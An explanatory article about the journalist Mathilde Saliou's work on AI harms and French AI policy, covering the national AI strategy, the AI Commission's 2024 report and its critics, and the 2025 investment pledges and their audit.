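# Mathilde Saliou on French AI strategy and the Paris AI Action Summit

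## Mathilde Saliou's journalism and French AI policy before 2024

Mathilde Saliou is a French journalist who covers digital technology for Next, a technology news site formerly called Next INpact. She also wrote *Technoféminisme* (2023), a feminist critique of the digital world. The French state has run a national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy since 2018, covering research, training, computing and adoption. It created an advisory AI Commission in September 2023 and hosted an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

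Saliou writes about harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, bad working conditions and environmental costs. Critics of AI policy tend to worry either about these present harms or about AI safety, the prevention of severe harm from advanced systems, such as loss of human control or misuse in cyberattacks.

### Career and the AlgorithmWatch fellowship

Saliou graduated from Sciences Po in Paris and has worked for The Guardian, Radio France Internationale, 20 Minutes and Les Inrocks, according to AlgorithmWatch's profile *Mathilde Saliou*. Journalismfund.eu's *Mathilde Saliou* also lists Slate France and the broadcaster Arte. She also writes a newsletter, Technoculture.

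Saliou became a reporting fellow in 2023 at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. Her four articles there give a good idea of what she looks for in a technology story.

The clearest case is *For Trans People, Online Transitioning Can Be a Nightmare*, about what happens in French databases when someone changes name and gender. French social security numbers begin with 1 for men and 2 for women, so a man who has transitioned needs a new number. The administration opens a new account instead of amending the old one, and Eliott, whom Saliou interviewed, lost his medical history and sick leave record that way. The welfare office corrected his gender but kept his old name, while his bank did the reverse. Another interviewee, Violet, found that the office in her new region didn't know about the change she had registered in her old one, and some of her benefits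 stopped for two months. The damage comes from the design of the records and from offices that don't share them, not from machine learning, but any automated system that relies on those records will inherit the errors.

*Work Inside the Machine* is about independent musicians and the "pre-save", a button that lets listeners add a track to their library before its release. Each click is a signal to the streaming platform's recommendation algorithm that the track deserves attention, so musicians without a marketing team have to collect clicks themselves. One singer told Saliou that she spends 80% of her time on promotion and 20% on music, and that 1.5 million streams bring in €4,000, half of which goes to her producer. Labels that have signed agreements with the streaming service Deezer get daily, weekly and monthly reports on their streams. Deezer's innovation chief thought younger artists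 should keep away from the data and concentrate on their music. A third article is about navigation apps that send heavy traffic down small-town roads.

Saliou wrote the remaining piece, *Fighting in the Dark*, with Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, and Naiara Bellio, a reporter there. It follows Europeans who tried to contest automated decisions. In France, the digital rights researcher Soizic Pénicaud and several associations used freedom of information requests to obtain, in November 2023, the details of the algorithm the welfare agency uses to identify possible fraud. Statistical analysis showed that the system treats disabled people, single mothers and poorer people in general as potential fraud risks, and in many cases their benefits are automatically suspended as a result. A case worker had earlier told Pénicaud that when people had trouble with the agency's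 system, she told them nothing could be done because it was the algorithm's fault.

### The argument of *Technoféminisme*

The Paris publisher Grasset published the book, which is subtitled "how digital technology is exacerbating inequalities". *Technofeminism*, a summary by the Brussels arts organisation Constant of a talk Saliou gave in February 2024, notes that she credits the web with giving women and minorities a place to speak and meet, from the first feminist forums to #MeToo. She also holds that it can speed up the inequalities they suffer. Her explanation of how this happens starts with data, moves to the people who build and fund technology, and ends with the money they hope to make.

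It starts with data. In an interview with Orange, the French telecoms operator, Saliou traced her interest to 2018, when she began to wonder whether AI was sexist. That year Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*. They collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by sex and skin tone, and ran them through three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made these errors:

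| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

An average over all faces would have hidden most of this, as would a comparison by skin tone alone, since Face++ did marginally better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Saliou told Orange that the models were better at "recognising the faces" of light-skinned men, which is slightly imprecise because Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether software can tell a woman from a man, a narrower task than identifying a person.

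On a slide from her talk to April, a French association that promotes free software, Saliou explains such errors with the programmers' adage "Garbage in, garbage out". A program learns from examples, so it gives worse results for groups that seldom appear in them. Buolamwini and Gebru had evidence that supported this explanation. Two face collections that researchers commonly used as benchmarks consisted of about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people, so a developer could score well on them and never notice the problem. But Buolamwini and Gebru could not examine the companies' own training data, so the link from skewed data to these particular errors is a well-founded inference.

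Saliou told Orange that the leaders of French technology companies and the venture capitalists who fund them are mainly white men. She said class matters too, because nearly all of them come from an elite whose training is expensive. In her account, digital technology "was built by people who live in a patriarchal society" and carries that society's assumptions. In her slides for the April talk, *Comment rendre le numérique plus inclusif ?* ("How to make digital technology more inclusive"; Saliou, 2024), she disputes the myths that digital technology is objective, impartial and neutral. Against impartiality she cited two studies of women in open-source software, which suited her audience because open-source developers like to think that only the quality of the code counts.

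Business incentives then keep the pattern going. Her example is the video game industry of the 1980s, when publishers who wanted a secure income chose young men in Western countries as their market and made games in which a soldierly hero saves his country or a princess. The choice made commercial sense, but it excluded other people.

Saliou also told Orange that a company whose product fails half the population risks losing half its customers. But commercial self-interest doesn't fix the problem when the people a system fails are not the ones who pay for it. A mother whom a welfare algorithm flags for fraud is not really the agency's customer, and she can't switch to another agency. The commercial argument is therefore strongest for consumer products and weakest for the public systems that *Fighting in the Dark* describes.

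The hardest part of the argument to prove is that unequal teams lead to unequal outcomes. *Gender Shades* measured how well products performed and did not examine who had built them. A later test suggests that companies can fix this kind of fault without changing their staff much. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini audited new versions of the same three programs, the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped by 18 to 30 percentage points, and public embarrassment had apparently been enough to bring this about. Saliou could fairly reply that it took two Black women researchers to look for the fault, and that the next one will be somewhere nobody has checked.

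Saliou also describes harms that don't come from faulty software. The book opens with online harassment, which she compares to street harassment and links to depression and, in the worst cases, suicidal thoughts. She also connects online radicalisation to the attacks on the Capitol in Washington and on the seat of government in Brazil.

Her remedies are more political than technical. She wants people to learn the main principles of digital technology, so that it no longer feels like something alien that controls them. She wants developers to talk to the people who will live with their systems, including about whether they want the technology at all: "We forget that we have a choice". She wants the law to break up concentrations of power such as Facebook, which billions of people use and one man controls. The April slides summarise these remedies as education, responsibility and power. She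 has little faith in companies' promises, and regards the AI ethics charters that Google, Microsoft and Facebook published after *Gender Shades* as "undoubtedly" a way to avoid regulation.

### Present harms and AI safety

Someone who reports on present harms can find a person whose benefits stopped and then demand the code. Someone who works on AI safety has to argue largely from tests of current models and trends in their abilities, because the outcomes that matter most, which the work aims to prevent, have not happened. The remedies also differ. Victims of a bad welfare algorithm need a right of appeal and an audit, while a model that could help attack a power grid should be tested before release, or perhaps not built at all.

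Still, the two camps agree on more than their quarrels suggest. Both want outsiders to be able to inspect powerful systems, and both distrust companies that write their own rules, so a safety campaigner could fully agree with Saliou's remark about ethics charters.

Saliou does not mention loss of control or catastrophic misuse in the Orange interview or the April slides. She comes closest when she raises the question of whether people want technologies "that could be dangerous to human rights". A passage near the end of *Fighting in the Dark* does address the risk of extinction from AI, which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had raised in September 2023. Saliou and her co-authors called this "a talking point boosted by the industry with no basis in fact" and added that many scholars think the scenario mostly distracts from the actual risks.

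That is a strong claim, and they did not argue for it or name any of the scholars. They had a point about the industry, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the one-sentence public statement on extinction risk that von der Leyen was quoting. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, had also signed it, and neither had an obvious commercial motive. The distraction argument also works only if attention is fixed, so that time spent on future risks is taken from welfare claimants. That may be true of a minister's schedule, but the three authors gave no evidence either way.

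Three people signed the article, so it is uncertain how much of this was Saliou's own view. The passage is also only one paragraph long, and her daily reporting for Next is a far larger body of work than her earlier pieces for AlgorithmWatch. AlgorithmWatch has since taken a milder line. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) states that the organisation takes both long-term and current risks seriously, but thinks that extreme visions of the future, hopeful or fearful, weaken the governance of AI.

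Meanwhile, governments had started to meet about AI safety. In November 2023, France, 27 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also agreed to study the risks together. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and ten countries and the EU agreed that their public safety institutes would work together. The next summit in the series was in Paris.

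### The national AI strategy up to 2023

French policy had instead begun as an effort to keep the country's mathematicians and engineers from leaving. In March 2018 Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered a government-commissioned report on AI. President Emmanuel Macron announced a strategy on 29 March, and the ministers in charge later wrote that Villani's work had directly inspired it.

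The funding came to about €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2022. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) breaks down the public share: €469 million went to research, €334 million to defence and security, €290 million to the economy, €204 million to modernising the state and €46 million to higher education. The funding paid for four new research institutes (in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse), 190 research chairs and computing capacity on the public supercomputer Jean Zay.

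The second phase, which the government announced in November 2021, shifted the aim from science to "economic success". The ministry put its cost at €2.22 billion over five years, though its own table adds up to €2.137 billion. The largest amount in the table, €781 million, was for skills and training. Another €635 million was for embedded AI, which runs inside devices such as cars and machines, and €361 million was for speeding up adoption.

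A further €226 million went to what the government calls *IA de confiance*, or trustworthy AI. The ministers described this as technology to evaluate, audit and certify algorithms, so that they would no longer be black boxes. This part of the plan is closest to the concerns of Saliou and of AI safety researchers, who also want tools to see inside a model. But the government treated trust mainly as a market in which France could lead. The plan's indicators of success for 2025 were numbers of students, start-ups and foreign scientists, and a 10 to 15% share of the world market for embedded AI. None measured whether AI systems treated people fairly or had been tested for danger, and none set a target for the number of women among the new specialists.

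Two years later, Pénicaud and her allies still had to file formal requests to learn how a French public agency scored its claimants. The administration had not published its rules, so better auditing software would not have helped them much.

The release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022 made France's AI plan outdated, because the plan's largest technical bet was on AI inside devices. In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up the AI Commission to advise on what France should do about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The commission, co-chaired by Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, and the economist Philippe Aghion, had six months to report.

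## The AI Commission's report of March 2024 and its critics

The AI Commission began as a "generative AI committee". Borne had promised it to business leaders on 28 August 2023 and launched it three weeks later, according to her office's press release, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2023). She wanted it to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution", a goal that more or less took for granted that France should compete.

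The result was the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), subtitled "Our ambition for France". President Macron received it on 13 March 2024. It makes 25 recommendations. *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), a summary by the Sorbonne's AI centre, SCAI, lists seven of them as priorities. On 26 March the co-chairs appeared before parliament's science and technology office, OPECST, which published the transcript as *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024).

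Fifteen people sat on the commission, six of them women. Several worked for companies with a stake in the outcome. Arthur Mensch ran Mistral AI, France's best-known developer of language models, and Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised it. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joëlle Barral was a research director at Google DeepMind. Other members included public-sector researchers, such as Isabelle Ryl and Gaël Varoquaux of the computing institute Inria, and a trade unionist, Franca Salis-Madinier of the CFDT. The commission held 600 hearings with experts and interested parties and took contributions from 7,000 people through a government app (p. 15).

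### The plan and its price

The commission asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years, or 0.3% of public spending (p. 5). The total of €25 billion is more than twenty times the €1.1 billion the state invested in the second phase of the national AI strategy.

The best-known proposal is a €10 billion "France & AI" fund to finance AI companies and help older firms adopt the technology. The fund would combine corporate private equity with public support (p. 10). In the longer run, the commission wanted to steer household savings towards innovation, for example by changing the tax on life insurance. Its reason was that American investment in AI was 20 times France's, and three or four times as high after adjusting for wealth.

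The commission thought public supercomputers would not provide enough computing power. It proposed a joint European order for private computing capacity. Companies that build data centres in France would get state guarantees of use and help connecting the centres to the grid. A tax credit would cover part of the cost of renting computing power for research and development, provided the computers were in France (p. 11).

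The commission based its training plan on a forecast of demand for AI skills. Job adverts that asked for these skills made up 0.35% of French online offers, and their number had grown by about 45% between 2019 and 2022. The commission expected the share to reach about 1.5% by 2034, which it translated into 56,000 posts a year in developing AI and 25,000 in deploying it. Specialised courses had only 16,687 places in 2021 (pp. 68–69). The forecast assumes that the hiring boom will continue for twelve years at the same pace of about 45% every three years. It also makes no allowance for AI doing some of this work itself.

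The commission wanted to make it easier for researchers to access health records by removing some of the prior authorisations the law required. It also wanted to add innovation to the mission of the CNIL, the data protection authority, and change the makeup of its board. On copyright, however, it backed the transparency rule in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to disclose what they trained their models on, and wanted technical standards that would let artists and publishers opt out effectively (p. 10). It accepted that human creators deserve fair pay (p. 51).

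Public researchers would get higher salaries, less paperwork and twice the specialised AI resources. Abroad, France would promote a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards and define how auditors check AI systems. An international fund of €500 million a year would pay for AI in the public interest, and companies that invest in computing power would offer 1% of it to developing countries (p. 6).

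### Growth and jobs

To justify the expense, the commission estimated that AI could add €250 billion to €420 billion to France's yearly output after ten years. It took the official forecast for French growth, 1.35% a year, and added the extra productivity growth that two earlier technologies had brought (p. 34). It did not estimate the gains industry by industry.

| Historical comparison | Extra growth per year | Total growth per year | Extra GDP in 2034 |
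|---|---|---|---|
| Digital technology, United States, late 1990s and early 2000s | 0.8 points | 2.15% | €250 billion |
| Electricity, Europe, 1920s | 1.3 points | 2.65% | €420 billion |

The arithmetic is sound, since compounding these rates for ten years from a GDP of about €2.7 trillion gives almost exactly the two figures in the last column. But the claim that growth "could double" fits only the electricity case, and only roughly. Elsewhere the commission carelessly referred back to gains of "€500 billion" (p. 36) and 1.5 points a year (p. 55), neither of which it had derived.

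The choice of comparisons matters much more than the arithmetic. Electricity took some twenty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to abandon the central drive shaft and rearrange their machines. The commission argued that generative AI would spread faster because it is easier to install, which is plausible, but its calculation starts the gains in 2024 with no delay. The digital comparison uses American growth, although the commission itself complained that France had benefited little from digital technology. Wealth per head rose by 29% in the United States between 2001 and 2022 and by 14% in France (p. 8). So even the lower estimate assumes that France will benefit from AI as much as the United States did from digital technology.

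The commission did warn that these gains would stop once every firm had adopted AI. AI might also speed up invention and so raise growth permanently, but the commission thought this effect was impossible to quantify (p. 36). It blamed the slowdown after the digital boom on a few dominant companies that had discouraged new ones, and worried that the same companies now start out ahead in AI. This argument is in Aghion's field of research and is probably the best part of the economic chapter.

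The commission was optimistic about jobs. It compared 321 French companies that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not. Employment had followed similar paths in the two groups before adoption, then grew faster among the adopters (p. 40). However, firms that used AI for marketing or administration cut middle-ranking administrative and commercial jobs. The commission admitted that adopters may take customers, and therefore jobs, from their competitors. For the effect on whole industries, it had to rely on American research, which also pointed to job growth. The French data also predate ChatGPT. One of the few studies of generative AI that the commission cited found that freelancers on an American platform got less work and lower pay after ChatGPT came out (p. 42).

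The commission's headline figure was that AI could directly replace only 5% of jobs. It came from the International Labour Organization, which had judged task by task what AI could do. But the commission also cited an International Monetary Fund study with a "relatively similar methodology", in which AI would strongly affect 60% of jobs and about half of those had high potential for automation (p. 43). That is about 30% of all jobs, six times the headline figure. The commission gave both figures in the text and put the smaller one in bold at the top of the chapter. Neither is a forecast of unemployment, since a job that AI could do may survive for reasons of cost, law or habit. But a reader who saw only the summary would get far too precise an idea of the risk.

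### Bias, work and the environment

None of Saliou's own articles on the commission was available, but her book and her reporting for AlgorithmWatch suggest where to press it.

The commission recognised bias, listing the "reproduction of stereotypes" among the side effects of existing systems (p. 6) and warning that some errors will persist where training data are biased or false. Its examples, though, are a picture of a car without doors and an American lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented (p. 30). The victims in Saliou's reporting are people like Eliott, who lost his medical history, or the single mothers whom the welfare agency's algorithm scored as fraud risks. The commission mentions fraud detection in its introduction as an everyday use of AI (p. 27), without suggesting that it might go wrong.

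The report did better on who builds the technology. Women made up 31% of French graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2019, and 19% of students enrolled in computing in 2023 (p. 69). The commission also cited the International Labour Organization's finding that jobs held mainly by women are about twice as likely as those held mainly by men to have high potential for automation. It argued that without more women in these courses, AI would worsen unequal pay, and it proposed raising awareness earlier so that girls choose these subjects. Saliou would presumably want more, because she also attributes the problem to investors and what they expect to sell.

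The commission foresaw surveillance, stress and "algorithmic management" at work, in which software is used to assign tasks and monitor the results. It wanted unions and employers to negotiate the use of AI, and admitted that French workers had so far had little say in it (p. 67). But it judged that existing law "appears sufficient" to protect them. Its evidence was a €32 million fine that the CNIL had imposed on Amazon for measuring warehouse workers' interruptions in seconds (p. 49). If the CNIL's willingness to fine a large company is the proof that workers are safe, the plan to also give it a mission to promote innovation seems unwise, because the two jobs may conflict.

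The environmental chapter is the weakest of these. The commission quoted an estimate that AI could use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2027, about as much as Argentina or Sweden, then gave reasons not to worry too much. It argued that companies would try to save energy because it is expensive. It also found it "hard to imagine" Google offering AI-assisted search to five billion users, because each such search used ten times as much energy as an ordinary one (p. 59). Google started to put AI-written answers above its American search results two months later. On mining and water, the commission noted that AI processors were less than 0.00026% of all chips made in 2022 (p. 60), but this figure counts a large data-centre processor and the chip in a bank card as one each.

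The commission also hoped that AI would cut emissions elsewhere, for instance by helping aircraft leave fewer contrails. It recommended more transparency about energy use and more research on models that need less energy. Both would help, although in the same report the commission asked France to attract as many data centres as it could.

### Catastrophic risk and the counter-expertise

Critics answered the commission's report with a counter-assessment, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), whose title reversed the report's. They wrote mainly about AI safety, which they said the commission never mentioned. Among other charges, they accused the commission of having conflicts of interest.

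The second charge is wrong if it means that the commission ignored catastrophic risk. A chart on page 30 includes biosecurity, cyber terrorism, "systemic accident" and "critical emergent behavior". The commission wrote that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new dangers (p. 31). A world body with binding standards is also more than many safety campaigners were asking for at the time.

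The critics would have had a stronger case if they had said that the commission treated the subject of extinction badly. The commission wrote that "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity" and compared fear of AI with the old fear that fast trains would blind their passengers (p. 29). But people who worried about extinction mostly feared later models, not those of early 2024. The commission's main argument was that no AI could yet surpass humans at every task, but a system would not need to do that to be dangerous. Being very good at hacking or virology might be enough.

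The report also cited the wrong document for the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its footnote cited the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the largest models. The report concluded that generative AI was no more help than an online search in producing physical, chemical or biological weapons, but the RAND Corporation study it cited covered only biological attacks.

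Oddly, the commission did expect AI to improve a great deal. It answered "yes", gradually and at an uncertain date, to the question of whether France should prepare for an AI smarter than us (p. 63). It even sketched a dystopia with weakened democracy, workers who no longer have a place, and wealth in a few hands (p. 64). The commission did not include humans losing control of the machines in this dystopia, and did not explain why.

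The charge of conflicts of interest is better supported. The membership page lists names without employers (p. 13), so readers must already know that Mensch ran Mistral. The commission declared that it had worked independently of "the executive and legislative powers" (p. 15), but this declaration does not cover companies, whose influence was the more obvious worry.

In its chapter on open models, which anyone can download and modify, the commission named Meta and Mistral as companies that had partly opened theirs (p. 56). It concluded that open models pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones, and recommended public support for them (pp. 57–58). On the same pages, it acknowledged that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent. It argued that restricting new models would not help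 because those already in circulation could do these things. That may be right about the models of 2024, but it doesn't cover a future model with new and more dangerous abilities, which nobody could withdraw after its release.

The commission's members should have given readers a list of their interests, though none of this proves that LeCun or Mensch slanted the report. Many people with nothing to sell support open models, including Varoquaux, who co-founded the free machine-learning library scikit-learn. The commission also called for tougher competition policy against dominant technology companies, which is unlikely to have pleased Google or Meta.

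Saliou argues in *Technoféminisme* that a narrow elite builds technology around its own assumptions, which gives a separate reason to object to the commission's membership. On that view, a commission full of technology executives would be a problem even if none of them stood to gain financially. Disclosure and recusal would address the critics' complaint about conflicts of interest, but Saliou's concern calls for including other people, such as benefit claimants or warehouse workers.

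Saliou, Kayser-Bril and Bellio argued in their article that talk of extinction distracts from actual risks, and the commission's report is a small test of that claim. The commission set extinction aside, much as they had, and promised to concentrate on existing risks. But its chapter on all the dangers of AI takes up three pages, and it gave fourteen to growth and jobs. If anything drew its attention away from welfare claimants, it was the hope of economic growth rather than talk of extinction.

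## The investment announcements of February 2025 and their results

None of Saliou's own articles on the investment plans was available, but official documents and other journalists' reports give a fairly full account of the funding. On 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris summit opened, President Macron announced on the television channel TF1 that French AI would receive €109 billion in the coming years. That was more than four times what the AI Commission had asked for, but the commission had wanted public money. According to the transcript on Vie publique, the state's public information site, Macron told the summit that the €109 billion was private investment, both French and foreign. Lennighan (2025), in *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI*, nevertheless called the sum a "spending commitment" by the French government.

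### Who pledged the money

The investors included the United Arab Emirates, American and Canadian funds, and French companies such as Iliad, Orange and Thales, according to Evertiq's *Stargate on the Seine*. Most of the money was for data centres, and the Emirates alone promised €30 billion to €50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). The Emirati money would pay for a campus with up to a gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025) describes the campus as the largest in Europe.

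The next largest known pledge came from Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager. TelecomTV's *Brookfield to invest €20bn in France's AI infrastructure* divides it into €15 billion for data centres, which Brookfield's company Data4 would build, and €5 billion for related infrastructure such as power generation. Lennighan pointed out that Iliad's €3 billion pledge referred to plans already under way.

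| Investor | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | AI campus of up to 1 gigawatt |
| Brookfield | €20 billion by 2030 | Data centres and related infrastructure |
| Iliad | €3 billion | Mostly data centres, already planned |
| All others | €36–56 billion | Mostly data centres |

The last row is the remainder, assuming Iliad's money is part of the €109 billion. The largest pledge had a range of €20 billion, so nobody could have known the total to the nearest billion.

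The private pledges were more than forty times as large as public spending on AI. The government said it had invested roughly €2.5 billion in AI since 2018, and a Sénat report put the cost of the national AI strategy at €2.4 billion. The most detailed figures, which are less flattering to the government, are in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. The state committed just under €1.3 billion in the first phase and €830 million in the second by the end of June 2025, about €2.1 billion in total. A wider count, including AI projects across the state's France 2030 investment programme, comes to €3.4 billion by the end of 2024.

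### Was it France's Stargate?

Macron told TF1 that the €109 billion was the French equivalent of Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank plan to spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure over four years. With round figures for population and GDP, the comparison looks like this:

| | Stargate | French pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $500 billion | $113 billion |
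| Population | 340 million | 68 million |
| Yearly GDP | $29 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Pledge per inhabitant | $1,470 | $1,660 |
| Pledge as a share of one year's GDP | 1.7% | 3.5% |

On these numbers, Macron's comparison if anything understated the French pledges. But Stargate has a four-year timetable and the French pledges have none, apart from some individual ones such as Brookfield's. If the French money takes more than about four and a half years to arrive, Stargate's annual spending per inhabitant will be higher than France's. As a share of GDP, France's annual spending will be higher unless the money takes more than eight years.

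The bigger problem is that Macron compared everything investors had promised France with a single American project. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, two and a half times the French total, according to Stanford University figures. Antoine Valentin, a right-wing member of parliament, cited those figures in a written question to the government in July 2026.

The Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025) estimates how much computing power France would need. Because France's economy is about a tenth the size of America's, the think tank proposed a minimum of a tenth of America's AI computing capacity, or 5 to 6 gigawatts by 2028. It put the French investment needed for Europe to hold its fair share of world capacity at €200 billion to €250 billion. The €109 billion was about half of that, even if every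 investor paid in full.

### The government's plans of 2025

The government had launched a third phase of the national AI strategy on 6 February, three days before Macron's television appearance. The prime minister, François Bayrou, opened the French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) with the sudden success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, which he compared to a meteorite. He wanted a European "strategic awakening". The plan had four priorities: computing power, talent, wider use of AI, and trustworthy AI.

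The state had turned down the commission's "France & AI" fund and its proposal to change the tax on life insurance, but it promised the same amount, €10 billion by 2029, through Bpifrance, the public investment bank.

Much of the remaining funding was not new. Apart from the Bpifrance money, the Cour des comptes gives amounts for five measures the government announced between February and July 2025, totalling €335 million. Of this, €170 million for cloud services and computing was in an earlier plan, and €40 million for research chairs was held over from the second phase. The other €125 million was new, with €100 million for ambitious applications of AI in industry and €25 million for chips and related software.

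"Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), a French government plan to get companies to use AI, followed on 1 July (*Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises*, 2025). Earlier plans had neglected this, and only 13% of small and medium-sized firms had adopted AI. The government wanted 80% of them to do so by 2030, along with half of the very smallest businesses and every large group. It planned to train 15 million working people, recruit 300 "AI ambassadors", guarantee loans, and pay 40% of the cost when a firm hired experts to look for ways to use AI.

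This last measure continued an older scheme, IA Booster, whose record should have made the government cautious. About 700 firms had paid for a first diagnosis, and about 120 had gone on to the next stage. A firm needed eight to ten months to turn a vague intention into a project it could start. The government's AI coordinator thought the results were mixed and the approach could not be scaled up. Firms may well adopt AI anyway, because the tools are improving and their staff already use them, but the plan would deserve little of the credit.

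### What the Cour des comptes found

The Cour des comptes was fairly generous about research and start-ups in its November 2025 report. France had risen from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index, an international ranking, in one year. The country had more than 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021, and they had raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. At the beginning of 2023 only one French company was working on generative models, and two years later there were about ten. The state had also more than tripled the capacity of the Jean Zay supercomputer, although researchers were asking for over five times the computing time it could offer.

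The auditors were much more critical of how the state managed the money. The government had announced €1.5 billion of state funding for the second phase, whose official aim was "acceleration", then cut it to €1.055 billion. By 30 June 2025 it had paid out only €289 million, or 27% of the reduced budget. (The Cour's headline figure of 35% is a share of the money committed.) The largest programme, which funds nine university centres for AI, committed no money until three years after the government announced it.

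The phase was also supposed to spread AI through the economy, yet only €10 million, 1% of the budget, went directly to helping companies adopt it. From 2023 the government spent nothing under the strategy on AI in public services. In the first phase, it had planned €128 million for university courses below doctoral level and spent none of it. The Cour judged that about a third of the recommendations in Villani's 2018 report had still largely not been acted on. It also complained that the government had started both the second and third phases without properly evaluating the previous one, so nobody could say which programmes had worked.

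The accounts include €36 million for AI safety, which the state had set aside to evaluate models and make them secure, in connection with Inesia, a national institute it created in January 2025. Six months later, it had not committed any of this money or chosen a body to manage it. That delay is not long compared with those of the other programmes, but the models Inesia is supposed to test change in less time.

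The Cour's main recommendation was a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister, with authority over the many bodies involved. It also wanted the state to favour uses of AI that save public money, including "precise and supervised" detection of tax and benefit fraud, and to calculate the savings. This second proposal is the part of the report closest to Saliou's work, and it is a little worrying, because a calculation of savings to the treasury would leave out claimants like those in *Fighting in the Dark*, or even count their lost benefits as a gain.

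In June 2026 the government announced another €655 million through France 2030, according to Valentin. Unsatisfied, he asked ministers to report on the first two phases target by target, including the 2025 target for embedded AI. He also complained that the post of national AI coordinator had been vacant for eight months, until March 2026. He attributed this last point to the Cour, which can't be right, because the Cour's report came out four months before the new coordinator arrived.

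### The projects in 2026

There seems to be no public count of how much of the €109 billion investors have spent. In January 2026 the economy minister, Roland Lescure, said the government had made sure the announcements turned into action, according to a French government press release (2026). But much of the evidence since then consists of more announcements.

The largest investment pledges came in June 2026 at Choose France, a summit where the government seeks investment from foreign companies. Investors there promised €93 billion for 71 projects, according to GDN Online's *France attracts $108bn foreign investment*. About half was from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, which plans to spend €45 billion by 2031 on three data centres in northern France with a combined capacity of 3.1 gigawatts. The sites are Dunkirk, Bosquel and Bouchain (Fortune, 2026). SoftBank's total could rise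 to €75 billion. Brookfield raised its plan from €20 billion to €30 billion, according to Oladimeji's (2026) *Brookfield Increases French Data Center Investment by €10 Billion*.

The Emirati campus is the best test of the original promise. Its owners are the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, Bpifrance, the American chipmaker Nvidia and Mistral. In June 2026 they announced an expansion to 3 gigawatts across France, which would bring their total investment to €7.5 billion, according to Semafor. SoftBank's project costs about €14.5 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate €7.5 billion would buy only roughly half a gigawatt. The partners may plan to borrow the rest or leave customers to pay for the chips. Either way, €7.5 billion is far below the €30 billion to €50 billion that the Emirates promised in 2025.

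The first site is Fouju, a village of 639 people south-east of Paris, where the campus would cover 70 hectares, according to a parliamentary question at the Assemblée nationale. The planned capacity has grown to between 1.4 and 1.6 gigawatts. According to another version of the question, this is comparable to the output of the Flamanville nuclear reactor, and the project is a campus in name only. Running at 1.4 gigawatts all year, the campus would use about 12 terawatt-hours, some 500 times what Jean Zay uses. Saliou's point about choice applies here, since the two governments had agreed on a campus before most people in Fouju could have had a say.

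The partners can reasonably answer some of these concerns. French electricity is mostly nuclear, so the same computing would cause more emissions in most other countries. Semafor also reported that the new centres would use waterless cooling, which addresses one of the most common objections to data centres, though such cooling often needs more electricity.

The case for these investments is weaker on jobs. *Data centers* (Montor, 2026) cites figures from Trendeo, a firm that tracks investment in France, of €67 billion for data centres in 2025 and 2,800 jobs, or about €24 million per job. Most of the €67 billion must have been announced rather than spent, since it is more than 2% of France's GDP. The industry promises 50,000 direct jobs by 2030. A data centre could still be worth having if it helps other companies grow, but its value would then depend on who gets to use it.

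That is also the strongest objection to calling these projects "sovereign". Observatoire des multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) argues that American technology companies and the financial sector will benefit most. Kloetzli (2026), in *Data centers en France*, cites a European Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will operate 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028. The Fouju campus has a better claim to the word than most because Mistral will be its main tenant, but an Emirati fund is a leading investor and an American company makes the chips.

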